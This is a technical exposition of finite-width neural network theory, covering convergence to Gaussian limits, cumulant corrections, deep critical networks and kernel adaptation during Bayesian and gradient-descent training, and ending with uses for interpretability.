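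The proof also needs independent weights in every layer, but a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step. Greg Yang's tensor programs cover this case. A tensor program is a list of instructions that multiply vectors by random matrices or apply a function to each entry, and the same matrix may appear many times. After a Gaussian matrix W has acted on k known vectors, its action on the directions perpendicular to them is still Gaussian and independent of the earlier results. If the number of steps is fixed and the width is large, these are almost all the directions. Yang used this to prove Gaussian limits for a broad class of architectures.

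For convolutional networks, Bassetti and colleagues give a more direct proof, similar to the kernel argument. They allow activation functions that grow as fast as exp(|h|), because the limit requires only finite Gaussian averages, but their large-deviation theorem requires roughly linear growth.

### How far a finite network is from the limit

A rate of convergence depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. The convex distance is the same quantity restricted to events in which the output lies in a convex set. For the Wasserstein distance W_p, one pairs each network output with a Gaussian draw so that the average p-th power of the gap between them is as small as possible. The distance is the p-th root of that average.

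Basteri and Trevisan gave the first bound for deep networks with Gaussian weights. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, found the optimal rate for one input. Trevisan then found the optimal rate for several inputs in Wasserstein distances, and Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, extended it to total variation. All these results hold for fixed depth and hidden widths proportional to n.

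| Result | Inputs | Distance | Upper bound, up to a constant | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | Finitely many | W_2 | n^{−1/2} | φ has bounded slope |
| Favaro and colleagues | One | Total variation, W_1 | 1/n | φ grows at most polynomially |
| Favaro and colleagues | Finitely many | Convex | n^{−1/2} | As above, invertible kernels |
| Trevisan | Finitely many | W_p for every p ≥ 1 | 1/n | Bounded slope, invertible kernels |
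| Celli and Peccati | Finitely many | Total variation, W_2 | 1/n | Polynomial growth, invertible kernels |
| Favaro and colleagues | A whole region | W_2 between functions | n^{−1/8} | Further conditions on φ and the region |

The kernels are invertible in most cases of interest. If φ is continuous and not a polynomial, they are invertible with biases if the inputs are distinct, and without biases if no input is a multiple of another. The kernel of a ReLU network without biases is not invertible if the inputs include a photograph and a copy at half the brightness, because the output for the copy is exactly half the output for the photograph.

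### Where the two rates come from

In the field theory, the rate n^{−1/2} corresponds to the standard deviation of the kernel, and the rate 1/n to the quartic term in the action of the outputs. For a single input, let the kernel C have mean C̄ and relative variance v = Var C/C̄². If the network's output is √C z and the Gaussian one is √C̄ z, with the same standard Gaussian z in both, the root mean square gap between them is about ½√v standard deviations, which is of order n^{−1/2}.

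This pairing gives a loose bound because it compares individual draws. An unusually large kernel and an unusually small one have opposite effects on the output density. These effects cancel on average to first order in C − C̄, leaving a term proportional to Var C, which is of order 1/n. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 100, σ_w² = 2 and no biases, v is 0.05. The pairing bounds W_2 by 0.11, while the actual distance is about 0.015.

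The general bound of Celli and Peccati has the same two ingredients as the field theory. For a Gaussian vector with a random covariance matrix C and a reference Gaussian with covariance K, they prove that the total variation distance and W_2 are both at most

c_1 ‖⟨C⟩ − K‖ + c_2 ⟨‖C − K‖⁸⟩^{1/4}.

The first term contains the shift of the mean kernel, which is of order 1/n. The second behaves like the square of a typical kernel fluctuation. Such fluctuations are of order n^{−1/2}, so the second term is also of order 1/n. The proof bounds the relative entropy of the two distributions, which controls both distances.

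These theorems leave the constants unspecified or very large, whereas the quartic correction gives the leading coefficient. Compared with a Gaussian of the same variance, one output on one input has

- a total variation distance of about 0.175v,
- a W_1 distance of about 0.189v standard deviations,
- a W_2 distance of about 0.306v standard deviations.

The network and the Gaussian differ most in the probability that the output lies either within 0.74 standard deviations of zero or more than 2.33 standard deviations from it. In the ReLU example, this probability is about 57.0% for the network and 56.1% for the Gaussian.

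Favaro and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 1/n for one input, even when the Gaussian has the right variance. Their rate therefore matches the field-theory correction. Their assumptions exclude the sign function, which is discontinuous and gives an exactly Gaussian output on one input. They conjectured that their n^{−1/2} rate for several inputs was not optimal. Celli and Peccati's bound confirms this, since the convex distance is never larger than the total variation distance.

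For whole functions, the choice of distance matters much more. A network with one hidden layer of n ReLUs, biases and a single number as input computes a piecewise linear function with at most n kinks. The slope of the limiting Gaussian process varies continuously, like Brownian motion, so the process is piecewise linear with probability zero. The total variation distance between the two random functions is therefore 1 at every width, although the Wasserstein distance tends to zero as the width grows.

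### Weights that are not Gaussian

With discrete weights, matching cumulants does not always determine the rate of convergence to a Gaussian. In the toy network with x = 1, φ(h) = h and no biases, let each first-layer weight be ±1 and each output weight ±1/√n, with equal probability. The output is then a sum of n random signs divided by √n. Its fourth cumulant is −2/n, but at width 100 the output is zero with probability 8%, while a Gaussian variable is zero with probability 0. The total variation distance from the Gaussian is 1 at every width because the output takes only finitely many values. The Kolmogorov distance, the largest difference between the two cumulative distribution functions, is at least 4% at width 100 and decreases as n^{−1/2}.

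*Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) bounds the Kolmogorov, Wasserstein and convex distances for general weights, and tracks the other parameters closely enough to cover networks whose depth grows with their width. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds W_2 and recovers total variation bounds when the biases are Gaussian, since a Gaussian bias smooths the steps in the example above.

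### The quartic correction as a theorem

Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the quartic term accounts for the entire 1/n correction to the outputs. Their approximate density covers any finite number of inputs and outputs, and for one output on one input it is the Edgeworth formula derived earlier. The total variation distance between this density and the true distribution is of order 1/n² if the depth is fixed and the infinite-width kernels are invertible. The coefficient 0.175v above is therefore rigorous up to an error of order 1/n².

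Their proof expands the Gaussian average of a bounded test function in the difference between the random kernel and its mean. The first-order term averages to zero, and the second-order term is the quartic correction. The third-order term is of order 1/n² because the third central moment of an average of n nearly independent terms is of that order. Expanding around the infinite-width kernel instead requires an additional quadratic term for the shift of the mean. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (2026) uses this second expansion and obtains errors of order n^{−m} for any chosen m, with matching lower bounds.

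Total variation controls only absolute errors. At width 100, an error of order 10⁻⁴ gives no information about an event of probability 10⁻⁹. The same formula could therefore fail far out in the tails even though the theorem holds.

### The hierarchy of cumulants

The field theory predicts that the 2k-th cumulant of the outputs is of order n^{1−k}. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) proves this for every k at fixed depth, both for the outputs and for their derivatives with respect to the inputs. The theorem requires either a smooth activation function or, for functions such as the ReLU, an invertible limiting covariance matrix.

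One step of the proof extends the earlier relation between the cumulants of the outputs and those of the kernel to any number of inputs and outputs. Because the outputs are Gaussian given the kernel, the law of total cumulance leaves only terms that group the 2k outputs into pairs, and each term is a k-th cumulant of kernel entries. Nica and Ortmann wrote out the formula for all k. (The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 found this short proof, and the paper also contains a longer human one.)

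The second step is to show that the k-th cumulant of the kernel is of order n^{1−k}. This would be immediate for an average of n independent terms. The neurons are not independent, but Hanin shows by induction over the layers that their dependence is weak enough to leave the order unchanged.

Hanin also shows that, to leading order, the 2k-th cumulant in one layer depends only on cumulants of order 2k or lower in the previous layer. For the fourth cumulant, this is the variance recursion derived from the Hessian of the action. For the sixth, one needs the third cumulant of the kernel, U_ℓ/n², which the Markov chain gives for one input:

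U_{ℓ+1} = σ_w⁶ κ₃(φ²) + 3F_ℓ G′_ℓ V_ℓ + F_ℓ³ U_ℓ + 3σ_w² F_ℓ² M″ V_ℓ².

Here V_ℓ = n Var C_ℓ, κ₃(φ²) is the third cumulant of φ² for one Gaussian neuron, and G′_ℓ is the derivative of G_ℓ with respect to C_ℓ. The first term is the skewness that a layer creates. The second arises because a large kernel also makes the next sampling error larger, the third passes on existing skewness, and the last comes from the curvature of M(C) = ⟨φ²⟩. (A January 2023 version of Hanin's paper has −3/2 in place of 3 in the last term, which appears to be an error.)

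For a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, C_1 = 1 and no biases, U is 44 after one hidden layer. After two layers it is 44 + 150 + 44 = 238, which matches the network's exact moments.

For functions like the hyperbolic tangent at σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0, Hanin solves the recursions at large depth. To leading order in 1/n, the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants, measured relative to the variance, grow as powers of L/n. He conjectures that the same holds for all higher cumulants.

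### When depth grows with width

In all these theorems the constants depend on the depth. If L grows in proportion to n, the kernel of a critical network remains random. Hanin and Nica proved this for ReLU networks with one input by analysing the product of layers directly.

With σ_w² = 2, no biases, C_1 = 1 and a fixed ratio L/n = γ, the kernel is a product of L independent factors, as explained earlier, and becomes log-normal. Each layer contributes a factor A with mean 1 and variance 5/n. Since ln A is approximately (A − 1) − ½(A − 1)², its mean is about −5/(2n) and its variance about 5/n. Summing over the γn layers gives ln C_{L+1} a mean of −5γ/2 and a variance of 5γ.

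An expansion around one saddle point instead gives the kernel, to second order, a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and variance 5γ. For fifty layers of width 100, this distribution assigns a probability of 26% to negative values of the kernel, but the kernel is a variance and cannot be negative.

The action shows why. Near a typical path, integrating out the conjugate kernel leaves a contribution of −n(C_{ℓ+1} − C_ℓ)²/(10C_ℓ²) from each layer. Measure depth by t = ℓ/n, so that one layer changes the kernel by (1/n) dC/dt and there are n layers per unit of t. The powers of n cancel, and the sum over layers becomes

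S = −∫ (dC/dt)²/(10C²) dt.

The large prefactor has disappeared, so no single path dominates. In the ordinary saddle-point calculation, the path C = 1 dominates because every departure from it has a large action. Over a depth comparable to the width, the kernel can drift far from 1 through many small steps, each of which adds almost nothing to the action. Including higher-order terms doesn't fix the expansion, because a log-normal distribution isn't determined by its moments. The variable x = ln C works better in this example, because the size of its random steps doesn't depend on x, and its action is quadratic.

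The kernel obeys the stochastic differential equation dC = √5 C dB, where B is Brownian motion. With two inputs, an ordinary ReLU network gives a trivial limit because the angle between the inputs shrinks as 3π/ℓ. Li, Nica and Roy avoid this by shaping the activation function, making it closer to linear as the network widens. For the hyperbolic tangent they use √n tanh(h/√n), which is about h − h³/(3n). Each layer's nonlinearity is then of order 1/n, and the combined effect of n layers is of order one.

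With σ_w = 1 and no biases, averaging the cubic term gives the drift of the kernel,

−C(α,β)[C(α,α) + C(β,β)] dt,

and the sampling errors add noise whose covariance between C(α,β) and C(γ,δ) is

[C(α,γ)C(β,δ) + C(α,δ)C(β,γ)] dt.

Li, Nica and Roy proved that the kernel of a shaped network converges to the solution of such an equation. Dividing all pre-activations by √n turns a shaped tanh network into an ordinary tanh network at the end of the critical line, with inputs smaller by a factor of √n. The kernel of an ordinary network at that point falls as 1/(2ℓ), so it is of order 1/n once the depth is comparable to the width, and it follows the same equation. Linearising the equation reproduces the relative kernel variance of 2ℓ/(3n) found earlier.

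Linear networks with several inputs have another effect that a first-order calculation misses. Nica and Ortmann solved their fourth cumulants exactly at any width and depth. For two perpendicular inputs with σ_w = 1, no biases and initial kernels of 1, the covariance between the two kernels is

⅓[(1 + 2/n)^L + 2(1 − 1/n)^L] − 1.

The terms of order L/n cancel, so the first-order theory treats the two kernels as uncorrelated. At L = n the covariance is about 1.71 and the correlation 0.27.

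### Which field-theory claims are proved

The theorems cover most of the theory for fully connected feedforward networks of fixed depth. The evidence for the finite-width corrections in recurrent and residual networks is mainly numerical.

| Claim | Status | Scope or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The action gives the exact distribution of the kernels | Proved | Gaussian weights, any width, any fixed number of layers or time steps |
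| Wide networks have the saddle-point kernel and Gaussian outputs | Proved | Fixed depth and a broad class of architectures; standard attention also needs many heads |
| The quartic term gives the 1/n correction to the outputs | Proved | Fully connected feedforward networks; controls absolute errors |
| The 2k-th cumulant is of order n^{1−k} | Proved | Fully connected feedforward networks of fixed depth |
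| The action gives the exponential rate of rare kernels | Proved | Activation functions with at most linear growth |
| A critical ReLU kernel is log-normal at fixed L/n | Proved | One input |
| Recurrent networks have the predicted 1/n kernel variance | Supported by simulation | ReLU networks of several widths |
| Extra layer averages correct the kernel theory of residual networks | Supported by simulation | Tanh networks with one input |
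| Slow growth of φ keeps the activity of noisy recurrent networks high-dimensional | Supported by simulation | The derivation drops a determinant |
| Relative cumulants of every order depend only on L/n in deep critical networks | Conjecture | Solved to leading order for the fourth, sixth and eighth |
| An action with a constant local quartic coupling describes a wide network | Heuristic | Works for closely spaced inputs; the derived coupling is non-local |
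| Finite width moves the edge of chaos appreciably | Heuristic | One reported experiment; the diagram calculations found no shift |

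## What the initial statistics say about a trained network

Training makes the weights depend on the data, so they are no longer independent Gaussian variables and the kernel recursion may no longer hold. How much of the theory still applies depends on the training method, the scale of the outputs and the number of training examples relative to the width.

### Conditioning the prior on data

Suppose there are m training examples with targets z = (z_1, …, z_m), and each target z_α is the network's output y_α plus Gaussian noise of variance ν. Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution by multiplying the probability of each draw of the weights by exp(−Σ_α (y_α − z_α)²/2ν) and renormalising. Gradient descent with weight decay and a suitable amount of added noise, known as Langevin dynamics, samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough. Ringel and colleagues acknowledge that this could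 take very long but report that outputs and pre-activations equilibrate well in practice.

At infinite width the prior is a Gaussian process, so the posterior is one too. Its mean at a new input is

k_*ᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ z,

where K is the initial kernel C_{L+1} on the training inputs and k_* lists its values between the new input and each training input. This is Gaussian-process regression. The hidden kernels keep their initial values, and so the network does not adapt its internal representation to the task. Ringel and colleagues describe this limit as lazy learning: even if the first-layer weights pick up information about the data, it has no effect on later layers.

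The initial kernel still determines which functions are easy to learn. Peraza Coppola and colleagues expand the target in eigenfunctions of the kernel and average over training sets, using an approximation for large ν. The mean prediction contains a fraction λ/(λ + ν/m) of each component, where λ is the eigenvalue. The network learns components with λ well above ν/m and barely learns those well below it. The paper's text swaps these two cases, but its formula is right. If the k-th eigenvalue falls as 1/k², quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of components the network can learn.

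### Frozen hidden layers at finite width

In a finite network the kernel varies between draws, and this changes the average error even if training leaves the hidden layers unchanged. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (Kim, 2026) calculates the change for a network whose hidden layers keep their random weights. Only the output weights are trained, by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on their size. The prediction has the same form as above, with ν now set by the penalty. K is the average of φφ over the last hidden layer of the actual network, which is (C_{L+1} − σ_b²)/σ_w² in the notation of the kernel action. The covariances derived from the Hessian of the action are therefore the inputs required for this calculation.

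With a single training example, the training error is ν²z²/(K + ν)². This is a curved function of K, so its average differs from its value at the mean kernel K̄. To second order the average is

[ν²z²/(K̄ + ν)²] [1 + 3 Var K/(K̄ + ν)²].

For a linear hidden layer of width 100 with K̄ = 1 and ν = 0.1, kernel fluctuations raise the average training error by 5%. Kim derives the corresponding formula for any number of examples, together with a bound on the remainder. (The word "loop" in the title is only a name for the second-order term, since the derivation expands a matrix inverse and uses no path integral.)

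The test error also depends on how k_* varies together with K. For example, if the test input is identical to the training input, k_* equals K in every draw, so the test error must also rise by 5%. Letting K vary but holding k_* at its mean would instead give a predicted rise of 132%.

Kim confirmed this numerically with one-dimensional inputs, 32 training points and 6,000 draws of the hidden layers. Leaving out the joint variation of k_* and K moved the predicted test error in the wrong direction for all three distributions of test inputs. With ν = 0.1, the fully corrected prediction was more accurate than the mean-kernel prediction in all 126 comparisons, which covered widths from 256 to 2,048. By a conservative estimate, the discrepancy shrank by a factor of at least 10.7. With much weaker regularisation, the expansion fails at these widths because (K + ν)⁻¹ amplifies small fluctuations.

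### When the hidden kernel adapts

Bayesian inference over all the weights lets the hidden kernels respond to the data. The noise adds ν to the variance of each output, so for one output the action for the kernels becomes

S_post(C, C̃) = S(C, C̃) + ln N(z; 0, C_{L+1} + νI).

Without data, the derivative with respect to the last kernel forced C̃_{L+1} to zero. Now it gives

C̃_{L+1}(α,β) = (1/2n) [ e_α e_β/ν² − A(α,β) ], with A = (C_{L+1} + νI)⁻¹,

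where e_α is the target minus the mean prediction on example α. The backward saddle-point equations pass this to the earlier layers, whose conjugate kernels become nonzero as well.

As with the atypical kernels above, a nonzero conjugate kernel reweights each neuron's states by exp(σ_w² Σ C̃φφ). The term e_α e_β makes neurons more likely if their activations across all the examples line up with the remaining errors. A neuron's pre-activations are then no longer Gaussian. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) finds the same structure for deep networks, with a non-Gaussian part proportional to the conjugate kernel. Helias and colleagues credit Seroussi and colleagues with pioneering this approach, called kernel adaptation, and follow the version in Fischer and colleagues' *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024).

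With a fixed number of examples and outputs, each entry of C̃ is of order 1/n, so it vanishes at large width and the kernel stays at its initial value. With about n outputs, their contributions add up to order one. With about n examples, each entry stays small, but the combined effect of the roughly n² entries on a neuron does not vanish.

Adaptation also persists at infinite width, with a fixed number of examples, if the output is divided by √n and the noise variance by n. The data term then contains −(n/2) zᵀAz, which is as large as the rest of the action, and the conjugate kernel tends to e_α e_β/(2ν²). Fitting a target of ordinary size now requires an output √n times larger than is typical at initialisation, so learning becomes a rare event of the kind large-deviation theory describes. *Beyond NNGP* proves that in this scaling the most probable kernel after training differs from the initial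 one whenever the targets are not all zero. This most probable kernel balances how rare it is under the prior against how well it lets the network fit the data.

A network with one linear hidden layer, σ_w = 1 and no biases shows what adaptation does. Take two perpendicular inputs for which the initial kernel is the identity matrix, let the noise go to zero, and set the targets to +1 and −1. With scaled-down outputs, the saddle point minimises

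½(tr C − ln det C) + ½ zᵀC⁻¹z.

The solution satisfies C² − C = zzᵀ. Its diagonal entries are 1.5 and its off-diagonal entries are −0.5, so the correlation between the two inputs in the hidden layer changes from 0 to −1/3. If both targets are +1, it changes to +1/3. The hidden layer learns to represent inputs with equal targets as similar and inputs with opposite targets as different.

### One number instead of a matrix

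When the number of examples grows with the width, the kernel has about m²/2 entries, too many for a prefactor of n to control in general. The linear network offers a way out. Its output is a sum of hidden pre-activations multiplied by output weights a_j. If one conditions on the a_j instead of the hidden weights, the output is Gaussian with covariance qK_0, where K_0 is the infinite-width kernel and q = Σ_j a_j². Only the number q fluctuates. Suppose K_0 is invertible, there is no noise, and the mean square of the targets, measured relative to the prior, is r. At large m and n, q satisfies

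q² − (1 − m/n) q − r m/n = 0.

When the targets are twice their typical size under the prior, r is 4. Then q is 1.23 with one example per ten neurons, 2 with equal numbers of each, and close to 4 when the examples far outnumber the neurons.

Without noise, q cancels from the mean prediction and changes only the spread around it. This also holds in the example with scaled-down outputs, where the hidden representation changes but the mean prediction is exactly the same as in Gaussian-process regression. An adapted kernel alone is therefore not evidence of better predictions.

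*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) generalises this kind of rescaling to deep nonlinear networks and proposes it as a baseline for theories of feature learning. According to the paper, rescaling all directions equally accounts for most of the large gap between infinite-width predictions and finite networks, so a theory that beats only the infinite-width limit may owe its success to the rescaling. The paper also criticises theories that adapt the whole kernel, because when m is comparable to n, solving their coupled m-by-m matrix equations is not fundamentally simpler than sampling the weights.

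*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports that a theory by Baglioni and colleagues, which rescales the kernel by a single global factor, closely matched numerical experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For convolutional networks, Aiudi and colleagues instead need a matrix that reweights the correlations between patches of an image. This reweighting lets a network emphasise some local patterns over others and outperform its infinite-width kernel, which no global factor can explain.

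An expansion in 1/n around Gaussian-process regression is less useful here. Ringel and colleagues find that its leading feature-learning term is proportional to m²/n times the cube of the prediction error. For this term to stay small as data accumulate at fixed width, the squared error would have to fall faster than m^{−4/3}. The measured exponents they cite are smaller, about 1 in some settings and between 0.26 and 0.58 in others.

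### Following the kernel through gradient descent

Most networks learn by gradient descent without added noise, so their final state is not a sample from the Bayesian posterior. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) extend the action to the whole of training, for continuous-time gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights.

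Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding products of the error on an example, the gradient signal in the layer above and the activations in the layer below. A pre-activation at time t therefore has one part that comes from the initial weights and another that comes from the history of training. Delta functions and Fourier integrals isolate the part with the initial weights, and the Gaussian average then goes through as before. The collective variables are now the feature kernel Φ_ℓ(α,t;β,s), the layer average of the product of activations on two inputs at two training times, and a gradient kernel G_ℓ, the same average for gradient signals. Two further arrays describe how the forward and backward signals influence each other, because both pass through the same matrix. (The early theory of vanishing gradients neglected this influence.)

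At large width a saddle point again fixes all the kernels. Each neuron in layer ℓ then follows

h(α,t) = u(α,t) + γ_0 ∫_0^t ds Σ_β [ A(α,t;β,s) + e_β(s) Φ_{ℓ−1}(α,t;β,s) ] g(β,s).

Here u is Gaussian with covariance Φ_{ℓ−1}, e_β(s) is the error on example β at time s, g is the neuron's gradient signal, and A is one of the two arrays that describe how the forward and backward signals influence each other. The number γ_0 sets the strength of feature learning. At fixed γ_0, the outputs are smaller by a factor of √n than in the standard scaling, as in the Bayesian example. If γ_0 goes to zero, the integral vanishes, the features stay fixed, and the initial tangent kernel determines the entire course of training.

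In this theory the conjugate kernels are zero at the saddle point, even though the features change during training. Each draw of the initial weights leads to exactly one training history, so training does not change the probability of any draw. The data instead influence the network through the equation for the neuron.

For the linear network with two perpendicular inputs, gradient descent multiplies the kernel in the direction of the targets by √(1 + γ_0²|z|²). With γ_0 = 1 and targets +1 and −1, this factor is 1.73. The Bayesian posterior starts from the same initial kernel and multiplies it in the same direction by 2. The two inputs end with a correlation of −0.27 under gradient descent, compared with −0.33 under the posterior.

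In nonlinear networks, one has to solve the equations iteratively, by sampling many neuron histories from the current kernels and recomputing the kernels from the samples. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the solutions described trained networks well at several widths, depths and strengths of feature learning, including cases where a static tangent kernel or first-order perturbation theory failed.

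The initial weights also remain visible in the trained ones. *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions* (Bordelon, 2026) describes a trained weight matrix as the initial random matrix plus a few strong directions added by training. The textbook formula for the resulting outlying singular values assumes that these directions are independent of the random part. In a network they depend on it, because the signals that produced them passed through the initial matrix, so the correct formula needs additional response terms.

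### Fluctuations during training

*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) expands the training action to second order around its saddle point. The calculation works as it does for untrained networks, except that a disturbance also travels through the prediction errors and through time.

One training example with frozen features shows what to expect. The error decays as z exp(−Θt), where Θ is the tangent kernel. If Θ varies between draws, then to leading order

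Var e(t) = z² t² exp(−2Θt) Var Θ.

Networks that all start from an output of zero therefore develop different outputs during training. These outputs differ most at t = 1/Θ and match again once the networks have fitted the example. Their predictions on other inputs continue to differ.

To test the theory with feature learning, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 tanh networks with one hidden layer of width 256 on a single example. The measured variances matched the predictions closely, and squared deviations from the infinite-width theory fell as 1/n. Stronger feature learning reduced the final variance of the test prediction, but in a deeper linear network it could raise the peak variance of the training error.

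With many examples the variance contribution to the training error grows as m/n, and the leading-order theory breaks down when m is comparable to n. Evaluating the theory also takes much more computation as m grows, because the Hessian has on the order of T⁴m⁴ entries for T time steps, or 10¹⁶ for 100 steps and 100 examples.

On CIFAR-10 the shift of the mean matters more than it did at initialisation. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight six-layer convolutional networks at each of several widths and averaged the predictions at each width, which removes most of the scatter. Even after averaging, narrow networks performed worse and learned more slowly. The learning rate inferred from the loss curves varied linearly with 1/n in wide networks but departed from this line below about 100 channels. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute the slower learning to a change in the mean tangent kernel.

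### How much an untrained network can tell us

A serious objection is that people care about what networks learn, and the statistics at initialisation contain no information about the task. In the linear example, the same initial kernel led to a correlation of −1/3 or +1/3 depending only on the targets. In *Mean field sequence*, an introduction for researchers who study the internals of networks, Dmitry and Lauren object to Gaussian-process limits in particular. In known settings, these limits only memorise examples of modular addition (addition on a clock face), while trained networks can learn a general rule. For some other functions that gradient descent learns easily, the limits need exponentially many examples. Dmitry and Lauren add that correction terms help only where the Gaussian process already performs well.

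The objection is right about what the network learns, but the initial statistics have other uses. We can use them to choose weight and bias variances that make a deep network trainable. In Bayesian inference, they give the prior, which is still needed alongside the likelihood however much the kernel adapts. Gradient descent doesn't use a prior in this way, but its theory describes how the same kind of kernel changes during training, starting from the values given by the recursion at initialisation. The initial weights remain a source of randomness throughout.

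Engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and transfer them to a large one. Ringel and colleagues show that dividing the outputs by √n and the noise variance by n makes the leading finite-width correction independent of n, which suggests how to rescale the settings. The calculation is valid only when there are few examples relative to the width, but the rule appears to work far outside that range, and they say nobody has explained why.

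Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to use renormalisation to separate the features that control a behaviour from the fine detail that does not. They aim to bound how much the neglected detail could change the behaviour, so that a dangerous tendency could not go undetected there. They treat eigenfunctions of the initial and tangent kernels as candidate features, ranked by eigenvalue. The results so far concern small models. Dmitry and Lauren report that experiments agreed very precisely with predictions by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel for a two-layer network trained on modular addition. These predictions covered the distribution of neurons and the fraction of the data at which memorisation gives way to the general rule.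 In their own experiment with two-dimensional inputs, Dmitry and Lauren trained 2,048 neurons separately, each in response to the same fully trained network, and together these neurons reproduced the distribution in that network. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing results apply to idealised or toy models, and expect rigorous bounds to come first in such models too.
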